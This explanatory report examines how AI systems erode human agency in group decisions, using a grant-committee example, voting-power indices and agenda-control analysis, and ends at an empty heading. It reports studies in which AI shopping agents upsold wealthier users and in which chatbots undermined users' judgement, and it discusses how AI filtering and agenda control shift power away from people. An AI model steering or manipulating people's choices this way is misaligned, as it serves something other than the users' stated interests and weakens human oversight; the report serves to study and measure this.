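# Human Agency in Decisions Made Jointly by People and AI Systems

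## What does it mean to lose agency in a human-AI decision network?

Human agency is the capacity of people to form aims, choose between courses of action and bring about what they have chosen. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists do not always use the term in the same way. Agency became a subject for AI policy once software began to take part in decisions that people used to make among themselves. Software now sorts job candidates, summarizes evidence for hearings and drafts plans for boards to approve. A person usually gives the final approval, but it is hard to tell whether that person still determines the result, and harder still to tell whether a group does.

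A *decision network* is a set of people and AI systems whose linked steps together produce a decision. Comes (2026), in *Sensemaking AI*, traces the question of how to divide work between people and machines to the 1950s, when Fitts drew up a protocol for air traffic control. Most frameworks since then have assumed one operator and one machine. Comes argues that this assumption no longer fits problems such as disaster response, where many people and systems work together and nobody knows in advance who will be involved.

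Some of these networks are ordinary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Starbucks Korea, where a campaign caused a national scandal in May 2026. A generative AI tool had reportedly written its slogan. Seven people had reportedly approved the campaign in four stages, some without opening the attachments, and the slogan was apparently added later without anyone's approval. In the Netherlands, between 2013 and 2019, AI systems flagged "high-risk" benefit applicants and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The Gaia Network, so far a proposal with a small prototype, would link many models of particular parts of the world, such as a single farm, so that people and AI systems could consult them before choosing a plan.

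In a small example, a foundation has one grant to give, and a committee of five awards it by majority vote. The foundation has received 200 applications, far more than the members have time to read, so it has bought an AI system that reads all of them. The system has no vote, and the committee holds the *formal authority*, meaning the recognised right to make the decision.

### The steps of a decision

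The vote on a grant comes late in the process. Before it, people have to say what the grant is for and cut two hundred applications down to few enough to discuss in a meeting. Afterward, people have to draw up a contract, pay the money and find out whether the project achieved anything.

| Step | In the committee | What the AI system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Members agree what the grant should achieve | Propose criteria based on past awards |
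| Finding options | Applications come in; members invite others | Search for candidates and invite them |
| Filtering evidence | Someone reads 200 applications | Read them all and pass on ten summaries |
| Recommending | Someone argues for a favourite | Score and rank the ten |
| Choosing | Five members vote | Cast a vote, if the rules ever give it one |
| Executing | The foundation signs and pays | Draft the contract and release the money |
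| Reviewing | Members check the results a year later | Write the progress report and grade it |

The foundation could hand software the tasks in every row except "choosing" and still truthfully say that five people decide who gets the money. In the "executing" row, the software would be an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions, unlike a simpler system that only answers questions.

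*Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), on decisions in corporations, uses a shorter sequence of trigger, decision and execution, with a possible check after each of the last two. People and AI systems can divide the work at every stage. In user agency, a person is in charge of the whole process and the software helps on request. In system agency, the AI system carries the main responsibility and mostly works alone. Anything shared is mixed agency. The scheme is useful for describing a workflow, but mixed agency is a very broad category. A system that corrects the spelling in the members' notes and a system that discards 190 applications could both fall under it, although only the second removes 95 per cent of the options before anybody votes.

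Comes points out that who decides is only part of the matter, because a system that filters, structures and sequences information also influences what people notice and what they find important. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) examines an earlier step, in which institutions define what they are deciding about. Need becomes a predicted cost, merit becomes a score, and risk becomes a probability. If the grant system scores "impact" by counting an applicant's past publications, the committee has adopted that definition of impact, quite possibly without discussing it.

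People may also lose agency by handing over the steps that follow a decision. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of research on human-computer interaction (HCI), separates agency in deciding from agency in executing. Several of the papers it covers suggest that people who decide without taking part in the execution have less agency. People in supported living, for instance, drew a sense of self from doing things themselves. A grant committee would lose little agency by having an AI agent type up a contract, but it may lose more if the agent can also choose the conditions.

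### One person's agency and a group's

*Individual agency* is the capacity of one person to form aims, choose and act on the choice. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break agency in general into seven capacities, each a matter of degree:

- representing the environment, oneself and the available actions
- having goals
- attaching expected values to actions
- selecting an action
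- planning and monitoring oneself over time
- learning from results
- doing all of this without outside control

They do not add these up into a score. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has a low agency profile, a person has a high one, and many different profiles lie between them.

The list helps identify exactly what a person has lost. If an ecologist on the five-member committee knows the applications only through ten summaries, her first capacity has shrunk, because she can no longer represent most of her options. She can still weigh, plan and choose as well as before, but the ten projects she is reasoning about may be the wrong ones.

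*Collective agency* is a group's capacity to make and carry out choices about its shared affairs. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents can also be an agent itself. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) address collective agency in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their concern is whether humans will remain able to shape collective outcomes.

Individual and collective agency can diverge. A member who loses a committee vote four to one does not get her way, but the committee has still made a collective decision. In the less familiar reverse case, each member privately asks an AI assistant for a second opinion, and all five assistants run on the same model. Each member deliberates and votes as she sees fit, but the committee may still have lost much of the benefit of five independent judgements. Shared suppliers are common. Chin and colleagues cite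 a 2025 count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. They worry about failures that strike many firms at once, but shared judgement would spread through the same suppliers.

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for agency. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025) reserves "agency" for intentionally starting something and "control" for the practical means of carrying it out. Other authors use the two words interchangeably. Only 58 papers in the 2023 HCI review, about a third of the total, explicitly defined agency or autonomy.

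### Control without a controlled thing

Chin and colleagues define *control* as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Their definition doesn't specify a thing being controlled, whereas much of the debate about AI is about whether people control the AI or lose control of it, in the everyday sense that a driver controls a car. They wanted a definition that would fit a political party or a schoolteacher as well as a power plant, and they complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom say what control is.

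The definition also requires that the goals be plausibly attainable, which excludes travel faster than light. The result must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, and it must not be due to luck, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning. The definition distinguishes the *entity*, which sets the goal, from the *system* that the entity uses to reach it. In the grant example, the committee is the entity, and its system includes the foundation's staff, the reading software, the voting rule and the bank.

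On this view, an entity needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set and change goals. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system also needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics, the study of regulation by feedback, calls requisite variety. Finally, the parts of the system must pursue aims that fit the aims of the whole.

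Each requirement can fail in the committee while its members go on voting as usual. If they want to fund flood protection but the software, tuned on past awards to universities, passes over a good application from a fishing village, the sensing part of the loop has failed. If applicants start using AI themselves and send in five thousand polished applications instead of two hundred, the committee lacks variety, much as research journals do in the paper's example when fake submissions swamp them. In this second case, people have lost some control without any AI system gaining it, which Chin and colleagues regard as an important and neglected possibility.

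Control in their sense always belongs to someone and applies at a particular level. A shepherd with a dog does not command each sheep but still has meaningful control of the flock. Similarly, the committee could give up control of the shortlist and keep control of the grant's purpose, and it might even be better off if the members spent the saved evenings on the finalists. The HCI review found similar trades in private life, where people blocked their own access to digital distractions to pursue longer-term aims. So delegation alone does not prove a loss of agency. It also matters whose control is at issue. If the foundation's director writes the scoring criteria, the director may gain the control that the committee gives up. Ji complains that work on human oversight looks mostly at the professional who uses the system, when the person being judged (in a grant round, the applicant) also needs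 room to understand and question the judgement.

Chin and colleagues discuss an objection to the definition from two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that an outsider can only disturb a social system, never command it, so control over politics was always a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that the gentler methods these critics recommend, such as observing a system and shaping its conditions, already amount to control in the broad sense. That seems right for a committee, which gets most of what it wants through rules and incentives. More awkwardly, the definition lets the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" depend on context. A foundation satisfied with three good awards in five would count as in control where a stricter one would not.

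The members can be in control by this definition even if their judgements about particular projects never affect an award. Suppose the software's first choice is always the project they would have picked after reading all two hundred applications, and they always vote for it. They set a goal and reliably achieve it, so they meet the definition. Describing what is missing requires the narrower idea of influence, which is how far the result would change if a member chose differently. Measures of voting power quantify influence.

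### Agency as a relation

So far, this report has treated agency as something a person or group has to a greater or lesser degree. Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* (2025) rejects that premise. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, it argues that agency is a status people attribute to one another, tied to who has to answer for what happened. In some languages, including Samoan, the grammar of a sentence can show whether the speaker regards someone as the agent. Chatbot users disagree about whether they are dealing with an agent, even when they share a language and a culture. The paper concludes that it makes no sense to speak of AI models with "increasing agency", and points out that such talk is convenient for companies that want to shift blame to their products.

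When a group uses an AI system to help choose a project and the choice turns out badly, the members often say that the system chose it, while the vendor says that the members voted for it. Who ends up as the responsible agent depends on this dispute, contracts and the law at least as much as on how the software works.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of conversations with a chatbot named Day, gives the relational view some empirical support. It found that the user and the AI built up agency between them as they talked, rather than agency belonging to only one of them. However, this finding rests largely on how participants perceived their own agency and Day's, so it is better evidence of how people attribute agency than of who steered the conversation. Chai and Railton's list counts against the relational view, since a vacuum cleaner can map a room whether or not anyone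 regards it as an agent.

The relational account works best for blame and less well for influence. Whether the ecologist's vote changed the award depends on how the other four voted, not on what anyone thinks of her. Influence within a group is therefore also a relation, but an outsider can work it out from the votes and the rules.

### Two concerns that come apart

People who say that AI threatens human agency may be worried about either of two things. The *practical concern* is that a person's choices make little or no difference to what the network decides. The *phenomenological concern* is that a person no longer experiences the decision as her own, whatever her real influence. ("Phenomenological" is the philosophers' word for how things are from the inside.)

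*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists "loss of human agency and autonomy" among its risks. The definition covers both AI decisions that diminish human control and people feeling disempowered, so an expert who rates the risk as severe could be concerned about either one.

The HCI review makes a similar distinction between the material side of agency, meaning what people can actually bring about, and the experiential side, meaning how free and in control they feel. Eighty papers dealt only with the material side, 46 only with the experiential, and 33 with both. Most of these papers are therefore of little help in understanding cases where people have more or less control than they feel they have.

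The *sense of agency* is the experience of causing and steering one's own actions and their effects. Psychologists divide it into a feeling of control in the moment and a judgement afterwards that "I did that". *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) applies this division to cases where a computer carries out a person's instructions.

Psychologists have long noted that people's sense of whether they caused something can be wrong. *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, an Association for Psychological Science report on a lecture by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, retells his story of a man in Paris who knew that the lights of the Eiffel Tower came on at six. He impressed his guests by flipping a switch in his flat at that moment. Wegner used the term "illusions of control" for such cases, in which someone feels they are doing something they aren't. The opposite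 happens with a Ouija board, where the players push the pointer but believe that it moves by itself.

Wegner was writing about single actions by single people. In a vote, no member produces the outcome alone, but we can ask the same two questions about the ecologist: did her choice make a difference, and did it seem to her that it did? Either answer can be yes or no, so she can end up in any of four positions.

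| | She feels that she decided | She does not feel that she decided |
|---|---|---|
| **Her control is real** | The other four are split two against two. She has read the finalists closely, argues for a wetland project and casts the third vote for it. | The other four are split in a secret ballot. She votes for the system's first choice, assumes that everyone did, and goes home thinking that the machine picked the winner. Her vote settled it. |
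| **Her control is not real** | The other four have already made up their minds to follow the system's ranking. She speaks warmly for the same project and believes that her speech carried the meeting. | The other four follow the ranking. She votes against it, loses four to one, and knows that nothing she could have said would have mattered. |

In the bottom row, the system affects the outcome through the other four votes. If her four colleagues had read the applications and disagreed with her, she would have lost an ordinary vote and the committee's collective agency would be intact. The row is troubling because all four votes follow the system's ranking. The table also simplifies, since both influence and feelings come in degrees.

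The top-left and bottom-right cells are the easy ones because the ecologist has an accurate view of her position. In the top-right cell, real power goes to waste. A member who believes that her vote has no effect has little reason to read the applications next year, and if she stops reading, her belief comes closer to being true. The bottom-left cell is harder to detect. Members who feel shut out complain, so a foundation that relies on complaints or satisfaction surveys will hear from them but miss the members who wrongly feel in control. It could even make matters worse while meaning well, by adding a friendlier screen or a "confirm" button that strengthens the feeling of control but doesn't affect the award.

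Ji's "illusion of opting" is a version of the bottom-left cell that applies to major decisions in a person's life or an institution. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" to mean confronting a momentous choice as one's own. She distinguished it from being converted to a new outlook by pressure and from drifting into a future by inertia. Ji argues that, with AI systems, people can appear to opt when they are in fact drifting or being converted. A system ranks the paths, and the person takes one without being forced. She may have plenty of options and feel no pressure.

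This argument is philosophical, illustrated by a few cases, and it leaves a difficulty unresolved. Teachers, brochures and colleagues also make some futures look sensible and hide others, yet few people would say that everyone who took advice was under an illusion. Ji answers that a person must be able to understand, contest and revise the terms on which options are presented to her. The ecologist, for example, cannot tell from ten well-written summaries whether the system helped her choose or steered her choice. To find out, she would need the scoring criteria and some of the other 190 applications.

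## How can control over a group decision be measured?

Any three of the five members of the grant committee can decide an award by agreeing on it, whatever the other two want. Theorists call such a group a *decisive coalition*. It is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. A coalition of four is decisive but not minimal, because the remaining three would still be decisive if one member left.

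Moon and Boudreaux build their model of collective agency on these coalitions. Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, a non-profit research institute in the United States. They take the coalitions from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, and add AI systems to the groups.

### The RAND model

The model has three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. On the grant committee, power is spread evenly because any three members can decide the outcome. The minimal size is three, and every minimal coalition consists of humans. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking these properties over time and across fields, so that people can compare changes and notice if the loss of agency speeds up.

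They also describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in deciding, as when the foundation cuts its committee from five members to three because software now does the reading. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power and become part of the decisive groups. In *AI agenda control*, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide. In an interview, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says he considers agenda control the most subtle of the three because people never learn about the options the system left out.

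Agenda control is also the hardest form of control to detect by counting coalitions. After the grant system has cut 200 applications to ten, any three committee members can still settle the vote, and all the members are human. The loss of control appears only if the analyst asks what the committee can decide among all 200 applications. These form 19,900 possible pairs, but the members can choose freely between two applications only when both are on the shortlist, which is true of 45 pairs. Any three members can therefore decide only about 0.2 per cent of the comparisons they might have wanted to make.

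Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest monitoring how far a group is from that point, beyond which, they argue, people might be unable to take control back. The simplest case is a dictator, a coalition with one member. Arrow's theorem, the best-known result in social choice theory, shows that when there are three or more options, any rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions makes one member a dictator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists have moved past the gloomy reading of this result and study the trade-offs between procedures instead. Moon and Boudreaux's end state calls for similar caution, because the mathematics describes only a state that a group could reach. Showing that any real institution is moving toward it would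 take evidence about those institutions.

The number of minimal coalitions is also a poor measure of the distance. The committee has ten minimal coalitions under majority rule. It would have five if it required four votes out of five, and only one, the whole committee, if it required unanimity. Unanimity fits the formal description of the end state, even though no AI system has gained anything and every member can now block an award. A human director who decides everything also fits that description. Boudreaux says in the interview that AI systems are in control in the end state. This is a claim about the coalition's composition, so the metrics need to be read together.

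### How often one vote matters

Coalitions describe the group, but the ecologist on the committee may want to know about her own position. A member is *pivotal* if her vote, given everyone else's, changes the result. The *Banzhaf index* is the share of the other members' possible vote patterns in which she is pivotal. For a group of *n* members choosing between two options, the formula is

*B* = *s* / 2ⁿ⁻¹

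where 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of ways the others can vote and *s* is the number of those patterns in which her vote decides.

Suppose that two projects remain and the ecologist has four colleagues, who can vote in 16 different ways. Her vote decides the outcome only if they split two against two, which happens in six of the 16. Her index is therefore 6/16, or 37.5 per cent, and so is everyone else's. This figure and the others for the committee are calculated from the voting rule, not measured in a real foundation.

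The index is named after John Banzhaf, who published it in 1965, although Lionel Penrose had already defined it in 1946. Banzhaf applied it to the county board of Nassau County, New York. As he understood the rules, its six members cast 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could reach 16 together. The other three held five votes between them but could never change a result, so they had no voting power despite having votes.

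A second version of the index rescales everyone's score so that the total is 100 per cent. *Voting in the European Union*, on how to weight the votes of member states, recommends this normalised version for comparing bodies of different sizes. For a question about agency, the absolute version above is more useful, because five equal members always have a normalised score of 20 per cent each, even if they almost never affect the decision.

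### Two AI systems get a vote

Suppose the foundation now gives two AI systems a vote each and requires four votes out of seven. Any four voters form a minimal coalition, so the committee has 35 of them. Only five are all human, while 20 contain three humans and one AI system, and ten contain two of each. A member is pivotal if the other six split three against three, which happens in 20 of their 64 possible voting patterns, or 31.25 per cent.

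| Committee | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones | Each human is pivotal | AI systems are pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, three votes to win | 10 | 10 | 37.5% | no AI voters |
| Three humans, two votes to win | 3 | 3 | 50% | no AI voters |
| Five humans and two independent AI systems, four votes to win | 35 | 5 | 31.25% | 31.25% each |
| Five humans and two AI systems that always agree, four votes to win | 15 | 5 | 25% | 62.5% as a pair |

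The row with three humans shows a weakness of the index as a measure of human agency. When the foundation removes two people, each remaining member becomes more powerful, since each vote carries more weight in a group of three. A calculation covering only the sitting members would show human power rising from 37.5 to 50 per cent, because it would leave out the two people who lost their seats and now have no power.

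The drop to 31.25 per cent is due to the group's larger size, since two new human members would have lowered everyone's index by the same amount. Each vote always counts for less in a larger group, but that does not make a parliament less democratic than a committee. The change specific to AI is that only one in seven minimal coalitions is now entirely human, whereas all of them were before.

The humans lose more if the two AI systems always vote alike, as they might if both ran on the same model. The pair then behaves like one member with two votes. It is pivotal whenever the humans split three to two, in either direction, and 20 of the 32 human vote patterns are like that. This gives the pair 62.5 per cent. A human is pivotal in only eight of 32 patterns, or 25 per cent. (The table counts the pair as one member, so there are ten minimal coalitions of the pair and two humans, plus the five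 that are all human.)

Real AI systems would probably agree often but not always. In *Voting Power of Teams Working Together*, Zwillinger (2013) extended the Banzhaf index to teams whose votes are correlated. He wanted to answer questions such as how much more unified Republicans in the 2013 US Senate would have needed to be to match the Democrats' power to end a debate. The same reasoning applies to the committee. If the two AI systems agree in nine votes out of ten, each human is pivotal 26.25 per cent of the time, close to the result for perfect agreement. If they always disagree, their votes cancel out and each human is pivotal 37.5 per cent of the time, as though the systems had never joined. A foundation concerned about its AI voters should therefore consider how often they agree as well as how many there are.

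Even so, any four humans who agree can outvote both AI systems. The pair's power depends on the humans disagreeing, and two humans who always voted together would have the same advantage.

The size of the advantage depends partly on the choice of index. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review, covers the Banzhaf index and two alternatives. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often a member's arrival turns a coalition into a winning one, across every order in which the members could join. The Johnston index divides the credit for each winning coalition equally among its critical members, so if there are *k* of them, each gets 1/*k*. The AI pair has 33.3 per cent of the total power under both the normalised Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index, and 53.3 per cent under the Johnston index.

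The Johnston figure is higher because of the ten coalitions in which the pair has the support of exactly three humans. Any one of those humans could leave and the coalition would still win, but it would lose without the pair, so the pair is given all the credit. The indices rest on different ideas of what it means to share power, so no calculation can settle which is right. An organisation that chose its index after seeing the results could report the pair's share of power as either a third or more than half.

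### An adviser without a vote

Most AI systems in committees do not vote, so a measure that covers only voters leaves them out. Suppose the two AI members leave and the five humans vote again by simple majority. One AI system recommends a project, and each member independently votes for the project with probability 0.9.

The majority follows the recommendation if at least three of the five do, and the probability of that is 99.1 per cent. The ecologist is pivotal only if two of her colleagues vote with the system and two against it:

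6 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0486

Her vote changes the result in about 4.9 per cent of decisions, but her Banzhaf index is still 37.5 per cent because the voting rule has not changed.

The gap arises because the index assumes that members vote independently and that each is equally likely to choose either option, as *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains. *Measuring voting power in convex policy spaces* (2013) notes that the independence assumption clearly fails in several practical settings. Theorists make these assumptions so that they can judge a constitution without knowing what its voters will prefer. The index therefore measures *voting power*, the potential that the rules give to a member, but her influence also depends on how the others actually behave. The members of a foundation can lose almost all their influence even though their voting power is unchanged.

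Members who lose influence in this way may win more often. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, separates decisiveness (a voter could have changed the outcome) from success (the outcome matched her vote). If every voter flips a coin, a voter's success rate is always one half plus half of her Banzhaf index, which measures decisiveness. Kirsch explains that this relationship no longer holds once votes are correlated.

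He studies correlation through a "common belief" model, in which all voters share the same probability of voting yes, which varies from one proposal to the next. If every value of that probability is equally likely, the model yields the Shapley–Shubik index. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) calls this assumption homogeneity and contrasts it with the independence behind the Banzhaf index. The AI adviser fits the same model, since the shared probability of voting for the first project is 0.9 when the system recommends that project and 0.1 when it recommends the other.

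| How five members vote | A member is pivotal | A member is on the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| Each flips a fair coin | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| All share a leaning, any strength equally likely | 20% | 80% |
| Each follows the AI system with probability 0.9 | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| All always vote alike | 0% | 100% |

A member who judged her influence by how often she got her way would think it had grown. The gap between how often a member gets her way and how often her vote is decisive is wider in larger groups. Under Kirsch's formulas, each member of a 101-person group with a shared leaning of unknown strength is decisive 1 per cent of the time and gets her way about 75 per cent of the time.

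These calculations describe only the members, but *influence games* can also give the adviser a score. In the underlying model, each person in a network adopts an option once the combined pressure from others who support it reaches that person's threshold. In *Power indices of influence games and new centrality measures for social networks* (2013), a coalition wins if its influence spreads to enough people. *Measuring satisfaction in societies with opinion leaders and mediators* (2016) applies influence games to groups in which some people sway others before the vote.

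Suppose that three members of the committee adopt the AI system's first choice as soon as they see it, and that only members' votes count toward the majority. The system can then win every vote on its own, which makes it a decisive coalition of one even though it has no vote. The committee is already in something close to the RAND end state. This measure is difficult to apply because someone has to know beforehand who influences whom, and how strongly.

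Control over a group decision can be measured from voting records. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) examined Germany's Pirate Party, whose members could delegate their votes to one another on a platform called LiquidFeedback. It compared the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, which are based on hypothetical votes, with direct measures taken from the party's voting history. The direct measures are an improvement because they reflect how people actually voted, but they do not show why people voted that way.

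### Agreement is not influence

Imagine two foundations whose committees each choose between two projects and match their AI system's recommendation 99.1 per cent of the time. In the first, each member glances at the recommendation and follows it with probability 0.9. In the second, the AI system always recommends the better project, but the members never see the recommendation. Each member studies both projects and independently identifies the better one with probability 0.9.

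The voting records of the two committees could look exactly alike. In each, a member is on the winning side about 90 per cent of the time and pivotal 4.9 per cent of the time. If a technician secretly reversed the system's recommendation, the chance of winning for the project it had originally recommended would fall from 99.1 to 0.9 per cent in the first committee but would not change in the second.

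Low pivotality does not prove that people have lost control. Five competent people who look at the same evidence will often agree, and then none of them is pivotal, but reaching the same correct answer does not take away their agency. High agreement with an AI system is ambiguous in the same way, since the people and the system may both be responding to the quality of the project.

To separate these cases, we need to know what the committee would have chosen if only the recommendation had been different. Nobody can hold the same meeting twice, so researchers compare similar decisions. A foundation could give old applications to committees randomly assigned to work with or without the system. The difference in their choices would estimate the effect of having the system. To test whether the system's ranking affects members' choices, the foundation could take pairs of projects with nearly equal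 scores from the system and randomly choose which to list first. This would be fairer to applicants than reversing a strong recommendation, but it would measure the ranking's influence only when scores are close.

An easier method is to have members record their choices before they see the recommendation, then compare those choices with their final votes. This would show whether a member changed her mind, but not whether she was influenced earlier, for example if the same system wrote the ten summaries on which she based her first choice. To test the filter, the foundation could add a few randomly chosen rejects to the shortlist, without labelling them, and see whether any win.

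Such a test needs many decisions. If a first-place ranking raised a project's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, the trial would need, by a standard calculation, nearly 400 decisions in each arm to have a good chance of detecting the effect. A foundation that awards one grant a year could not learn this from its own meetings. It would have to pool its data with others or pay people to sit on mock committees, and they may not behave like people spending real money.

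Without a comparison group, researchers have little evidence of how much an AI system influenced a group decision. *Beyond majority common ground in human and AI decision systems*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes software that rewrites policy proposals to win wider agreement. The chosen rewrite raised agreement among simulated respondents. In a separate survey, 58.1 per cent of people agreed with a rewritten proposition, but no comparison group judged the original at the same time, so the thesis does not treat that figure as an estimate of the rewrite's effect.

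In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about randomised trials of people working with AI and found methodological challenges at every stage of a study. The solutions they document include standard task libraries and version-controlled evaluation infrastructure. Versions would matter in the foundation's trial because a supplier might update its model halfway through, and the early and late committees would then have received advice from different versions of the model.

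### Overrides, time and scope

Because such trials are slow and expensive, organisations will want signs they can monitor daily. Boudreaux proposes three in RAND's interview: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time and space they have to decide, and how wide the AI system's authority is. He cares more about the trend in each than its level, since each delegation may be sensible on its own. He offers no data on any of them and no threshold for concern.

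The override rate is the easiest measure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. A manager who sees only the rate cannot tell whether a drop means that the system improved or that reviewers became less attentive. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and reviewers catch half of its errors and never overrule a correct recommendation. They then override it in 10 per cent of cases. If a better version is wrong in only 4 per cent of cases and reviewers still catch half of its errors, the override rate drops to 2 per cent. It would also drop to 2 per cent if the system stayed the same and reviewers caught only one error in ten.

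The foundation could tell them apart by occasionally inserting cases in which it knows the recommendation is wrong. The share of these errors that reviewers catch measures their attention, whatever the system's overall accuracy. A high override rate does not guarantee control either, since people can overrule good advice out of habit or irritation. The override rate also leaves out the 190 applications that never reached the members, because they had no recommendation to override.

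Review time is more informative when it is very short. A member who approves a forty-page application after thirty seconds has not read it, and some of the approvers in the Starbucks Korea case reportedly never opened the attachments. Longer times are hard to interpret. Reading 200 applications for twenty minutes each takes almost 67 hours, while reading ten summaries for five minutes each takes 50 minutes, and the foundation bought the system to save that time. The foundation would learn more by asking whether a member who doubts a summary has time to fetch the original, question the applicant and persuade her colleagues before the vote. Boudreaux's phrase "time and space" seems to cover this, but a log of minutes would not record it.

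Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) avoids such proxies by directly analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, to find how often the AI undermined users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. This measures individual agency rather than control over a group decision, because five people with sound judgement can still have a shortlist that leaves out the project they would have wanted.

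An organisation can establish the scope of an AI system's authority before anything goes wrong, from contracts, software permissions and the rules of procedure. Boudreaux asks whether a system handles one task or many, but a simple count would be misleading because it treats trivial and important tasks alike. The foundation would need to weight each task by how much the system could change the award through it, and by whether a person could still undo the result. A system with permission to release the money has only one task, but the applicant may have spent the money by the time the members review the payment.

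## How does AI steer a group without a vote?

The agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux worry about is much older than AI. Committee chairs have long decided which options a group considers and in what order. The classic demonstration of how much the order can matter uses only three voters and three options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
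| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. The group's preferences form a cycle, although each voter's own preferences are consistent.

Now suppose that the chair puts two options to a vote and then pits the winner against the third.

| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
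|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

The chair decides the winner by holding that option back until last. The chair can get any of the three results this way without voting, and the minutes will show two fair majority decisions.

Voters who know one another's preferences can anticipate this. If the chair starts with A against B, voter 1 can work out that A would then lose to C, her least favourite. She votes for B instead, and B wins both rounds. But even if everyone plans ahead like this, the three orders still produce three different winners, so the chair only has to choose a different order.

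Cycles are fairly rare in small groups. If three voters rank three options at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 per cent. Without a cycle, one option beats each of the others and wins in any voting order, so the only way to stop it is to keep it off the ballot. Leaving options out is therefore a more dependable way to control the agenda than ordering the votes. The foundation bought its AI system to leave options out.

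### Half of the choosing

Suppose that in a quiet year the foundation receives only 100 applications. The AI system cuts them to ten, and the committee picks one. Information theory gives us a way to compare the two contributions. One *bit* of selection halves the number of options, so cutting *N* options to *n* takes log₂(*N*/*n*) bits:

- AI system: log₂(100/10) = 3.32 bits
- committee: log₂(10/1) = 3.32 bits
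- total: log₂(100/1) = 6.64 bits

The system and the committee have each done half of the selecting. The committee does its half in a meeting, with arguments and minutes, but nobody there sees the system's half. In a normal year, with 200 applications, the system does 57 per cent of the selecting (4.32 of 7.64 bits).

In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader describes the same arrangement in business, where a recruiter reviews an AI-generated shortlist and a credit officer studies a risk score. He argues from such examples without experimental evidence. The law has started to address these earlier steps. In its SCHUFA ruling, the European Union's highest court treated a credit score as a decision in itself when lenders rely on it heavily.

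Counting bits measures how many applicants the system removed, but not which ones. If the 90 applicants it removed from a pool of 100 were all ineligible, the committee lost no one it could have chosen, but the count is still 3.32 bits. A filter that removed 90 applicants at random would also get 3.32 bits, although it wouldn't steer the committee toward anything in particular.

Above all, the measure doesn't account for whose criteria the filter uses. If the committee had asked for coastal projects run by registered charities and only ten applications qualified, the committee would have done nearly all of the selecting, and the software would only have saved it some reading. If the system instead inferred what counts as merit from past awards, nobody on the committee chose the basis for rejecting 90 applicants.

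Even when people state their criteria, a system may not follow them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco ran 325,000 trials in which 13 AI models chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes for 32 fictional users. Eight of the models systematically picked more expensive options for richer users than for poorer users who made the same request, according to Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*. Asking for the cheapest flight narrowed the price gap between rich and poor users more for some models than others, leaving about $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 but $208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. The researchers invented the users and the inventories, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed. Still, a grant system might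 similarly favour famous universities after the committee had told it to ignore reputation, and nobody could tell from the ten summaries.

A filter may also reward qualities that nobody thought to mention. MediaCat UK's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds* describes a simulated marketplace in which AI agents chose among eight products. Replacing a human-written description with an AI-written one raised a product's market share by 2.69 per cent on average, though most of the time it made little difference. Similarly, an applicant who writes her own proposal might be slightly less likely to pass an AI filter than one who has AI write it.

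### Rankings and defaults

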